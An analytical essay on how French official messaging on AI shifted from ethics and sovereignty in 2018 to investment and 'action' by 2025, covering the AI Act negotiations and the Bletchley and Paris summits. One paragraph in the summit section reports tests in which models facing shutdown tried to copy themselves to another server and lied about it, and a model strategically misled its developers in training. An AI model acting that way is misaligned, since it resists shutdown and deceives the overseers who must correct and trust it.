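# French official messaging on AI, 2018–2025: from ethics to action and sovereignty

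## The message of 2018: ethics, investment and independence

France has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence since March 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron presented "AI for Humanity" at the Collège de France in Paris. In February 2025 he hosted the AI Action Summit, also in Paris. The tone of French official statements on AI changed between the two events. The usual account is that France moved "from safety to action", with officials first worrying about the technology's dangers and later wanting more of it, sooner. Whether that is right depends on what officials said in 2018 and on what "safety" means.

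AI safety, the theme of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including harm from misuse and loss of human control. Its most extreme concern is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI ethics covers bias, opaque decisions, privacy and accountability in systems already in everyday use. For example, bank software that turns down applicants from poor districts raises an ethical problem, while a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen raises a safety problem. AI sovereignty is the ability of France or Europe to build, run and choose AI without depending on foreign companies or governments, though speakers differ on how much independence this requires. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which developers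 build many applications. The term "foundation model" dates from 2021, so no policy in 2018 could have used it.

### Who speaks for France

The president sets the official message on AI. Even the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government dossier with a text signed by the then prime minister, François Bayrou, credits Macron with starting the strategy and leading it since 2017. Advisers at the Élysée, the presidential palace, prepare what he says. The prime minister directs the government and commissions reports for it, while the economy minister and the digital minister (often a junior one) do most of the talking about companies and rules. Envoys handle particular jobs. Anne Bouverot, for example, appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris* as the president's special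 envoy for organising the 2025 summit.

The evidence these people produce varies in quality. A speech shows what a government wants people to hear, but it is easy to give. A demand in a negotiation shows what a government will use its influence to get, though the demand may be an opening bid. A signature on a summit declaration shows what wording a government will accept. Budgets show priorities, though ministries often present old money as new. If a company stood to gain from a policy, or an adviser held a stake in that company, that shows a motive but doesn't prove that the motive determined the policy.

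### The Villani report

The government's aims already included both ethics and investment before Macron's strategy. The *Timeline des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'IA* (2022), from the Observatoire de l'IA (Panthéon-Sorbonne), lists among the aims for 2017 investments of more than €25 million each in ten French start-ups within five years, and the conclusion of an ethical debate on algorithms under the data protection authority, the CNIL. In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, six months to draft a strategy. Villani's proposals were only advisory, but Macron drew his own plan from them.

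Villani (2018), in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, wanted the state to concentrate on four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. He chose them because they serve the general interest, might give France and Europe an advantage, and need the state to organise them. His main instrument was data. Because a few very large companies held most of it, he wanted the state to get firms to pool their data and, in some cases, to force them to open data of public interest.

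Villani argued that countries that lead in AI would capture much of the value of the systems it transforms and would also control those systems, putting the independence of other countries in doubt. The United States and China were ahead and investing far more than Europe. He wrote that France and Europe could already be regarded as "cybercolonies" in many respects, a term he took from a 2013 report by Catherine Morin-Desailly. His French examples were an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry, and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. In his view, market forces alone would not guarantee political independence.

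Villani's proposals were milder than his diagnosis. He thought that France and Europe would not necessarily win their place in AI by creating a "European Google", and he favoured data, public procurement and research. The technology writer Olivier Ezratty complained at the time that the mission's interim paper had promised an ambitious industrial policy and that the final report offered very little of one. That seems somewhat harsh, given the space Villani gave to sector platforms and public purchasing, but it is fair if industrial policy means building large companies.

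The ethics chapter was more concrete. It began with the "black box" problem. One can observe a deep neural network's inputs and outputs, but nobody can trace how its hundreds of thousands or even millions of parameters lead to the final decision. This matters far more when a bank is refusing a loan than when a network is sorting photographs of cats and dogs. Villani called for research into more explainable models and for a body of certified public experts who could audit algorithms during court cases, during investigations by independent authorities, or at the request of the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman.

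The auditors could sometimes work without the source code. To check a recruitment website for sex discrimination, for example, they could submit a very large number of invented CVs from men and women with the same career paths, and compare the interviews and salaries offered. The law could require the site's owner to provide an interface for these tests. Villani also wanted developers to carry out a "discrimination impact assessment", modelled on the privacy assessments in European data protection law. He proposed a national ethics committee for digital technology and AI, like the one France has had for medicine and the life sciences since 1983.

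Villani mentioned existential threats only in passing. "Aside from these purely speculative considerations", he wrote, debate tends to settle on the everyday algorithms that order news feeds and influence access to jobs and credit. He did not argue the point, but his introduction suggests why he had so little patience with the subject. There he linked the "myth of Singularity" (the idea that machine intelligence will outrun ours and transform everything) to prominent figures in AI, then immediately complained that California dominates "in word and in thought". Scepticism about existential risk thus appeared alongside the wish for independence from Silicon Valley in the French texts from the beginning.

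Under the chapter heading "How Do We Stay in Control?", Villani discussed police patrols that follow predictive software and judges who would find it easier to accept a risk score than to overrule it. He was concerned with officials' control over decisions, not with what people now call AI safety, although the heading sounds like it. His remedy was to make sure that a person always answers for the decision.

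Villani came closer to addressing safety when he discussed weapons. He noted that civilian firms were now developing the components, so anyone with a grounding in AI could turn them into weapons, and he proposed an observatory for the non-proliferation of autonomous weapons, modelled on those for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This was a serious concern about misuse. But he also wanted France to lead on regulation without first giving up advanced military capabilities or falling behind other states.

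### The speech of 29 March and the interview

Macron closed the conference at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018. According to Cassard's *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019), he set out four lines of action: strengthen research and attract talent; open up data so that AI "champions" could emerge in France; finance projects at French and European level in fields from health to mobility; and frame a political and ethical debate. He promised €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term, including nearly €400 million for calls for projects and challenges in breakthrough innovation. According to the Reuters report *France to spend $1.8 billion on AI to compete with US, China*, published in The Daily Herald, the aim was to reverse a brain drain and catch up with the American and Chinese technology giants.

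The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's press kit from that November, *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), lists greater transparency of algorithms and a framework for "European sovereignty" among the priorities of the speech. Villani made sovereignty one of his three keywords when he presented his report at the same event. In Cassard's account, he explained it as protecting citizens by law, choosing which sectors to favour for the public good, and deciding which values go into the algorithms. Sovereignty in this sense is the power to make rules, which overlaps heavily with ethics and does not require the company that builds the system to be French.

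Indeed, the government was courting foreign companies. ARY News' *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* reported that Google's DeepMind was about to open a research centre in France, and that its head, Demis Hassabis, and Facebook's Yann LeCun both dined with Macron around the time of the launch. At the conference Hassabis discussed with the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, how to produce AI champions. Facebook gave $3 million towards the state's new supercomputer for AI research, a gift that the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche advertised in its press kit. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, was also on the conference programme. The organisers put him in a discussion on the limits and possibilities of neural networks.

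Within days, Macron was more pessimistic about AI in an interview with the American magazine *WIRED*. He said it could "totally dismantle our national cohesion and the way we live together" (Axios, *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy*, 2018). He was "dead against" letting machines decide to kill, because someone must always bear responsibility. *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (Mawad, 2018) reported that he also promised to increase "collective pressure" on companies to make their algorithms transparent. He thought the technology giants might one day be judged too big to govern, though he expected that to be a problem for the United States and not for Europe.

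In 2018 Macron warned of a danger to democracy from opaque systems, the abuse of personal data and very large companies. He also made a practical argument that if the state could not guarantee citizens that a system was free of bias, people would "eventually reject this innovation", as Axios quotes him. Villani had made the same point about public distrust holding back AI. Both men saw ethics partly as a condition for adoption, so neither saw much tension between regulating the technology and racing to develop it.

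His list of industries differed a little from Villani's. He hoped to build the leading European ecosystem in mobility, defence, health care and financial technology, but he left out the environment.

### From "an IPCC for AI" to the second phase

Macron's most original proposal in the speech was a "GIEC" of artificial intelligence, after the French acronym for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He wanted independent experts from around the world to assess scientific developments and inform democratic debate. France worked on the idea with Canada. In September 2019 Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the AI strategy across ministries, told a parliamentary committee that the G7 summit at Biarritz had produced an agreement to create it as the Global Partnership on AI. The record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la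 stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), is probably the most useful document on what the strategy had become in practice.

The partnership started work in 2020 with fifteen founding members, a secretariat at the OECD and expert centres in Montréal and Paris. Its first working groups dealt with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. It never came close to the standing of the climate panel, and in 2024 the OECD absorbed it into its own AI work.

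Unlike the speeches, Pailhès also ranked the aims of the strategy. The two main ones were to locate the economic value of AI in France and to promote a European ethical model against political influence from Asia and commercial influence from North America. He placed protecting sovereignty against foreign systems among the aims he called "doubtless less central". He said that American laboratories had hired away many French researchers, and that it was better for them to employ these researchers in Paris than in California.

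Spending followed a similar order, with about €700 million of the €1.5 billion going to research, €400 million to the armed forces, €290 million to the economy, and a smaller share to public services and health. Ethics had no ministry of its own, so Pailhès handled it himself. The ethics committee that Villani had wanted began as a pilot within the existing medical ethics committee. Pailhès already saw a difficulty in the AI law that the incoming president of the European Commission had promised. He said the debate would have to balance a European standard against the competitiveness of European companies.

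The government launched the second phase of the strategy in November 2021, giving priority to training and to AI that was "embedded", "frugal" (sparing with data and energy) and "trustworthy". Trustworthiness here was largely an engineering matter, because a manufacturer that puts a learning system into a train or an aircraft must be able to guarantee how the system will behave.

That concern dated from the first phase, and it was the closest the funded programme came to safety. In July 2018 the government had launched a "grand challenge" on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche put its budget at about €30 million over three years, or some two per cent of the public money in the plan. Such work can help prevent serious accidents, but the ministries had set it up for industrial products whose purpose is known in advance.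 Testing a general model for dangerous abilities before its release is a different task. Neither Macron's announced priorities nor the budget Pailhès described to parliament provided for such tests, or for people losing control of an advanced system. Few governments had thought about either in 2018, but France had still hardly taken up safety in the Bletchley sense by 2022, before it supposedly abandoned safety for action.

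## What France asked for in the AI Act negotiations

In the first half of 2022, France held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate European laws. It therefore drafted the Council's working versions of the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The Commission wanted to regulate AI by use. The law would ban a few practices, impose heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or borrowers, and leave most of the rest alone. The Commission had proposed no rules for foundation models, which are hard to regulate by use because their developers do not know what customers will do with them.

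Slovenia, which chaired the Council before France, added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the law until somebody put it to a regulated use. The Council changed this significantly under the French presidency, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023).

### The French draft of May 2022

France deleted the Slovenian article and replaced it, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), with rules that put duties on the developer before anyone had chosen a use for the system. If a general-purpose system might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, its provider would have to manage the risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider would assess its own compliance,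 keep the documentation for ten years and give other companies the information they needed to build lawful high-risk products on the system. The same rules would also apply to open-source systems.

Two exceptions greatly narrowed these duties. The first exempted any provider that stated in good faith, in the instructions, that customers must not put the system to any high-risk use. A provider could not rely on this statement if it had good reason to expect misuse, and it had to act if it learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse". The second exempted all micro, small and medium-sized companies, which EU law defines as those with fewer than 250 employees and with turnover or assets below a set ceiling. Mistral AI, the Paris start-up at the centre of the later dispute, would therefore very probably have been exempt in its first year.

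A presidency is supposed to find wording that other governments can accept, so the draft is weaker evidence of what France wanted than a paper that France signs in its own name. Still, in 2022 French officials were willing to write binding duties for the makers of general-purpose AI. "Misuse" in the draft meant, for example, screening job applicants with a system whose maker had ruled that out, so the officials were not thinking of safety in the Bletchley sense.

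The Czech presidency then proposed that general-purpose systems with high-risk uses meet all the high-risk obligations. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and adopted an Article 28b, with duties for every foundation model, whatever its use.

### Investment before regulation

The Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. That day, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, Macron announced €500 million to "create champions" in AI, as AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023) reported. A national champion is a domestic company that a government promotes to compete in a strategic industry. Arthur Mensch, whose company Mistral was a candidate, was on stage with Macron. Mistral was four weeks old and had just raised €105 million. According to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023), Mensch told Macron that he thought regulation was necessary, but that the version under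 discussion in the Parliament was likely to hamper innovation.

Macron answered that the worst outcome would be for Europe to invest much less than the Americans and the Chinese and yet start by regulating. According to AFP, he had also urged the EU to pass its rules as soon as possible. Kramer Levin's *France's Take on Artificial Intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* gives a longer version of his answer, in which he wanted France to take part in regulation "with the broadest possible scope" because a tight scope would make innovation rigid. His meaning is rather unclear, but he seems to have wanted general principles and few detailed obligations.

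Macron's ministers were blunter than he was. Le Maire, still economy minister, said "Let's not start by regulating before investing and innovating", because Europe would then be regulating American technologies (Tech Monitor, 2023). The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the Parliament's position "excessive" and said Europe had to develop its own generative models within months or depend on foreign ones for decades. French officials had feared dependence before, but in 2018 Villani and Macron had treated regulation as a help to adoption, whereas ministers now wanted to postpone it.

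*France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) contrasted Macron's promise to "invest like crazy" with the warnings that American AI executives were giving in Washington. The headline goes beyond the article, in which Macron says nothing about extinction.

### The deadlock of November 2023

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission were by now settling the text in trilogues, the closed negotiations where they finalise most EU laws. After the session of 24 October, they seemed close to agreement on two tiers of rules. All developers of foundation models would have to meet some transparency requirements, and developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess those models' risks and submit to audits. Kohn and van Neerven note that the upper tier would have applied mainly to companies from outside Europe.

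At a technical meeting on 10 November, the week after the Bletchley summit, France and Germany, with Italian support, opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size. The Parliament's team left two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have put the law's chance of passing at perhaps zero or ten per cent. Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had been lobbying their governments. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped Mistral.

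The voting rules made the objection serious. A law needs the support of governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of it. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) concluded that statutory rules for foundation models could be expected to fall short of a qualified majority in the Council.

On 17 November Macron sent a video message to the launch of Kyutai, a new non-profit AI laboratory in Paris. He said the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" (Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023)). The next day the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal, non-binding position paper.

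### "Mandatory self-regulation"

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany objected to "un-tested norms" for foundation models but accepted the rest of the law. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", following principles that the G7 had just agreed. The mandatory part was the model card, in which a developer describes how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. The governments' examples of what to include were the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of bias studies, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

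A European body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first, but after an observation period the EU could design them, following an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches. The three governments also rejected any two-tier system.

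A parliamentary official called this "a declaration of war" (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) asked how a rule could be mandatory with no mechanism to enforce it. He is right about sanctions, but he overstates when he says there would be no external check, since the proposed body could have provided one.

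Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* described the move as a U-turn. It was one in legal form, since France's 2022 draft had proposed binding duties with generous exceptions and France now wanted a code without fines. The reasoning changed less, because in both texts France attributed the danger to how the technology was used. The non-paper also added a request that codes protect foundation models "against abuse".

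### Does the risk lie in the application?

The governments wrote that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The same model can write a birthday poem, where a mistake harms nobody, or rank patients in an emergency ward, a use for which the AI Act already had rules. Further rules for the model itself would burden every developer with untested standards because of dangers that arise only in some uses.

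Mensch made the same argument with an analogy that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog on 16 November (Willison 2023). He compared a foundation model to an engine and said one cannot regulate "an engine devoid of usage". He added that nobody regulates the programming language C just because people can write malware in it.

The analogy's main weakness is that a program in C does what its author wrote, while a foundation model comes with behaviour that its developer trained into it, and the customer faces Villani's black box problem. A small company can test the model, filter its answers and perhaps train it a little further, but it usually cannot see the training data and cannot repair the original model. The law professor Philipp Hacker argued in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that correcting an error once at the source is better than correcting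 it a thousand times in deployment. Bareis added that the non-paper would move the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies.

Hacker also disputed the claim that rules for models would stifle European developers. He cited an estimate that compliance would cost about one per cent of the development budget, even for models somewhat below the frontier. That estimate leaves out delay and legal uncertainty, which may worry a start-up more than the expense. Fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, warned in *Le Monde* that giving up on an ambitious law would weaken Europe's historic position (*Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, 2023).

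The argument for regulating uses is also weak when the user is a criminal. If someone asks a model for help with a chemical weapon, there is no supplier of a finished product to hold duties under the Act, and only the developer can test before release whether the model is able to help. The argument is much stronger for risks that depend on a setting the developer knows nothing about, such as how much weight a tired nurse gives to a score on a screen.

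### The deal, and a hospital tool

By late November the three governments had shifted the Council's position considerably. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic duties and binding rules for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency replied on 27 November that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

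The political deal of 8–9 December 2023 set rules that went well beyond those France had sought. All developers of "general-purpose AI models", the final name for foundation models, would have transparency duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" would have more. The law presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Hacker thought that only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two others, had passed that threshold at the time. He put the models behind ChatGPT and Bard at around a tenth of it.

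Suppose a company with twenty employees licenses a foundation model and builds a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency from the nurses' notes. The tool underrates chest pain in women because the model was trained on old medical texts that describe heart attacks mostly in men. Ranking emergency patients is a high-risk use, so under any version of the Act the company must manage risks, test and document the tool, and design it for human oversight. The hospital must follow the instructions and have competent staff supervise the tool. The versions differ in what they require of the model's developer.

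| Text | What the developer of the model owes |
|---|---|
| French presidency draft, May 2022 | Risk management, data checks, documentation and help for the company, unless the developer is small or has excluded high-risk uses |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Tests to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights; checks of the data for bias; documentation for the company; registration |
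| Non-paper, November 2023 | A model card, with no fines at first |
| Final Act, all models | Documentation; information for the company on capabilities and limits; a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Final Act, systemic risk | All of the above, plus model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity |

The Parliament's text would have required the developer to look for this kind of error, since harm to patients is a foreseeable risk. Under the non-paper, the company might have learned of the error from a bias study on the model card, if the developer had run the right one. Otherwise the company would have had to find the error through its own tests and take sole responsibility for it.

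On this point, the final Act is closer to the non-paper than one would expect from the dispute. The developer must tell the company what the model can and cannot do, much as a model card would, but now faces fines for failing to do so. This duty does not apply if the model is open-source and below the threshold. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from two days before the deal, already included a similar exemption, which suited Mistral's practice of publishing its models.

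The upper tier would hardly help the hospital, because it covers large-scale harm. The Act's preamble gives examples such as help with chemical or biological weapons and the loss of human control. This tier is the part of the law closest to AI safety, and France had opposed having such a tier at all.

### From Toulouse to assent

Macron criticised the deal in Toulouse on 11 December. According to the Financial News Agency, he complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented, and would do so faster and more strictly than its rivals. He objected above all to the rules for foundation models, which Britain would not have, and said Europe would have to revisit them if it lost leaders or pioneers because of them. This fuller report shows a narrower complaint than the headline of Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*, which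 makes it sound as if he had rejected AI regulation as such.

French officials then tried to reopen the deal. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for Euractiv, reported that they sought to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or even defeat the text. But Belgium, which now held the Council presidency, refused to negotiate the text further. Germany dropped its resistance at the end of January, and Italy, which was chairing the G7, wanted to avoid a public dispute. The French government was also divided. The economy ministry led the resistance, while the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police.

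On 2 February 2024 France voted in favour, "with strict conditions", and the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. "We have been heard", the economy ministry said in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, which listed a regular review of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of trade secrets among the French gains. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) described this as France backing down on both the threshold, which it had considered too low, and the copyright provision, which it had considered too broad. Open Future's account seems more accurate, because negotiators had fixed the operative articles in December and the definition of systemic risk did not change.

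France had obtained mainly a declaration by the Commission about how it would apply the law. In its formal statement on the law's adoption, in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), France welcomed an "innovative text" and reminded the Commission of that declaration, especially the promise to keep the criteria for classifying models up to date.

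### After adoption

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In July 2025 the Commission received a code of practice from thirteen independent experts. The code, which includes a chapter on safety and security, is voluntary, as the non-paper had proposed, but it helps developers meet binding duties rather than replacing them. Meta refused to sign. Mistral was among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Mistral's prospects had been a large part of the case against binding rules, but its signature suggests that it could accept them once they were law.

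France then pressed for changes to the rest of the Act. "We will simplify", Macron said at the Paris summit in February 2025, adding that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world" (Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*). In July, more than forty large European businesses asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act, and the Commission refused. By November, France and Germany both supported postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and on 19 November the Commission proposed a postponement in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

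The main dispute in the 2026 talks, over AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, was not a specifically French one. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) reports that governments and Parliament had already agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Talks still failed on 29 April because Parliament wanted to move these products out of the Act's main regime and into the laws for each industry, a change that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, favoured. Negotiators reached a compromise on 6 May, and the governments' ambassadors confirmed it a week later (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). For general-purpose models, the April dispute was over which authority should supervise AI systems built by the same developer as the underlying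 model (Council of the EU, 2026).

The negotiations show France's priorities more clearly than its motives. Over the winter of 2023–24 it risked the whole law to keep binding rules off foundation models, which it had not done for the transparency or auditing that Villani wanted in 2018. But France would have signed the same non-paper whether it believed Mensch's argument about engines or merely wanted to shield his company. If it only wanted to shield Mistral, its opposition to the two-tier proposal is harder to explain, since a high threshold would have spared Mistral in 2023 and burdened its American rivals. France may have been thinking of the larger models it hoped Mistral would build.

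## What France said and signed at the AI summits

### Bletchley

France signed a declaration on the dangers of foundation models at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Le Maire, the economy minister, spoke for France; Heywood (2023) lists Macron and the German chancellor among the notable absentees. Nine days after France signed, its negotiators opposed binding rules for foundation models.

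In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), France, 27 other countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm meant misuse, and the signatories worried especially about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Unintentional harm included "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in which a system does something people didn't want. Developers of unusually powerful systems therefore had a particularly strong responsibility to test them. The declaration is not binding and does not mention extinction. It also covers bias, privacy and deceptive content, and recommends "pro-innovation" regulation, so a French minister could support much of it.

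Le Maire praised the meeting and defended the decision to invite China. "Nobody really knows what the risks on the longer term might be", he told reporters, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*. He said companies and states should therefore work on regulation together, but that innovation had to come first and that he wanted a "European OpenAI". In Bloomberg Law's *France’s Le Maire Says Nvidia’s AI Dominance Stifles Competition* (2023), he put Nvidia's share of specialised AI chips at 92 per cent and said it would be "a failure for all of us" if one country had all the technology, companies and skills.

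The declaration attributes the risk of catastrophic harm to the models' capabilities. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy, which had all signed it, wrote in their non-paper that the risks lay in the application of AI and not in the technology. The two texts do not formally conflict, since the declaration is favourable to codes of conduct and lets each country choose its own approach. But a government that took the declaration seriously would be unlikely to have written the non-paper. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, observed that France signed warnings of grave threats while downplaying them.

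On the opening day of the Bletchley summit, Britain announced that South Korea would host the next meeting in six months and France the one after, in a year's time (Dunya News' *South Korea and France to host next two AI Safety Summits*). Bouverot later said that France had volunteered. In a press release quoted by Fox News, the digital minister, Barrot, called Bletchley the first "Artificial Intelligence Security Summit" and thought it natural for France to host the second. (The French word *sécurité* means both safety and security.) Le Maire added that some developments and uses of AI posed security risks, which countries could best deal with together. In November 2023, the French government was still presenting the Paris meeting as a safety summit.

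South Korea held a smaller summit in Seoul in May 2024. It dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, broadening the subject before France did. Sixteen companies at the summit, including Mistral, promised to assess and manage severe risks from their models. That same month, France issued a joint declaration with China, which addressed safety and existential risks according to *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025).

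### A new name and agenda

Bouverot explained the name "AI Action Summit" in July 2024, in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which keeps people from being "on the front foot". She said the organisers chose "action" to show, after two summits, that they were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted to review companies' existing voluntary commitments, not add new ones. In the longer run she preferred technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them.

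Her second reason is the better one. A promise that nobody checks is worth little, and many people who worry about advanced AI would have agreed with her and concluded that governments should check the promises or make them binding. France had resisted binding rules for models the previous winter, so "action" in Paris had to mean something else.

Bouverot also restated the case for regulating uses of AI, in an interview on the day a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. She pointed out that losing access to a chatbot is annoying but does not delay flights. When an industry such as aviation adopted the models, she said, special procedures were necessary. She thought red-teaming and frontier models meant little to citizens around the world, and she wanted the summit to discuss cancer detection, education and the climate.

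The agenda had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Trust covered both safety and cybersecurity, on which the national cybersecurity agency presented several months of work with French and foreign partners (ANSSI's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025)). The agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system might escape human control. The International AI Safety Report came out in January, before the summit began. Yoshua Bengio led this scientific assessment, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and had the backing of thirty countries.

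The Paris summit was also much larger than Britain's, which had been limited to 100 people. France brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* notes made consensus much harder to reach.

### "Science fiction"

Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said of loss of control that "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment". On 5 February she told members of parliament that the more people understood and tried AI, the more they would see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than science fiction (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025)). At the opening ceremony on 10 February she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" (China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025)).

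There was some evidence by then. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research reported giving leading models a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Several, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied about it when questioned. In the same month Anthropic and Redwood Research reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. The researchers had designed these situations to bring out such behaviour, and the attempts at copying failed. Bouverot could fairly have said that no AI system had escaped human control, but her claim was stronger, and these experiments count against it. When Villani dismissed existential threats as speculative in 2018, there were no such results.

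She did not always avoid the subject. In an article published three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises, along with concentrations of power and the consequences for jobs and the environment. The phrase is vague enough that it could refer to a general unease about technology.

She stressed other kinds of risk, including inequality between countries. She said in the podcast that people in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia needed computing power, data and practical training to take part in AI at all, and she called this the summit's main goal. The result was a foundation for public interest AI, whose funding the chairman of the parliamentary hearing put at €2.5 billion over five years. Governments were to provide half of the money, and industry and philanthropy a quarter each.

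France also addressed AI's energy use. With the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, it led a coalition for sustainable AI, which began with 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies (French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025)). Bouverot told members of parliament that France wanted a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese ones, based on smaller open-source models for specific uses. Such models need less computing power, so they use less electricity and also suited France, which had less computing power than its rivals.

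Bouverot paid much less attention to bias, the central worry of 2018. When the podcast's host asked how much time she spent worrying about it, she replied that bias was an issue in the real world too, then turned to the shortage of women in AI and the gender balance of the summit's photographs. The move to "action" had pushed aside the British safety programme and also much of the old French ethics programme, including Villani's audits of algorithms.

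### Macron's two speeches

Macron closed the first day with a speech to ministers, investors and entrepreneurs (official text: Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He hailed €109 billion of private investment and explained why France deserved it. He said the country trained 40,000 data scientists a year and would train 100,000, and that it had found 35 sites for data centres. Nuclear power supplied more than three-quarters of its electricity, he said, and it had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. Referring to Donald Trump, he said a "good friend" across the ocean said "drill, baby, drill", but in France it was "plug, baby, plug".

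Macron urged European companies to buy European. He said that Americans, Chinese and Indians choose a very good domestic product over a foreign one, and called this "a good reflex". Data centres would get permits under a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy", named after the rebuilding of the cathedral following the 2019 fire. This meant setting a deadline, streamlining the procedures and putting somebody in charge.

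The words "safety", "risk" and "sovereignty" do not occur in the speech, in English or in French, while "accelerate" and its relatives occur thirteen times. These counts are only weak evidence that France had stopped caring about danger, because Macron was addressing investors and told them that he would discuss "smart regulation" and the public interest with heads of state the next day. He also promised to go on protecting copyright and children. His appeal to buy European was about sovereignty even without the word, and the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* calls the future of AI a political issue, "one of sovereignty", in its foreword.

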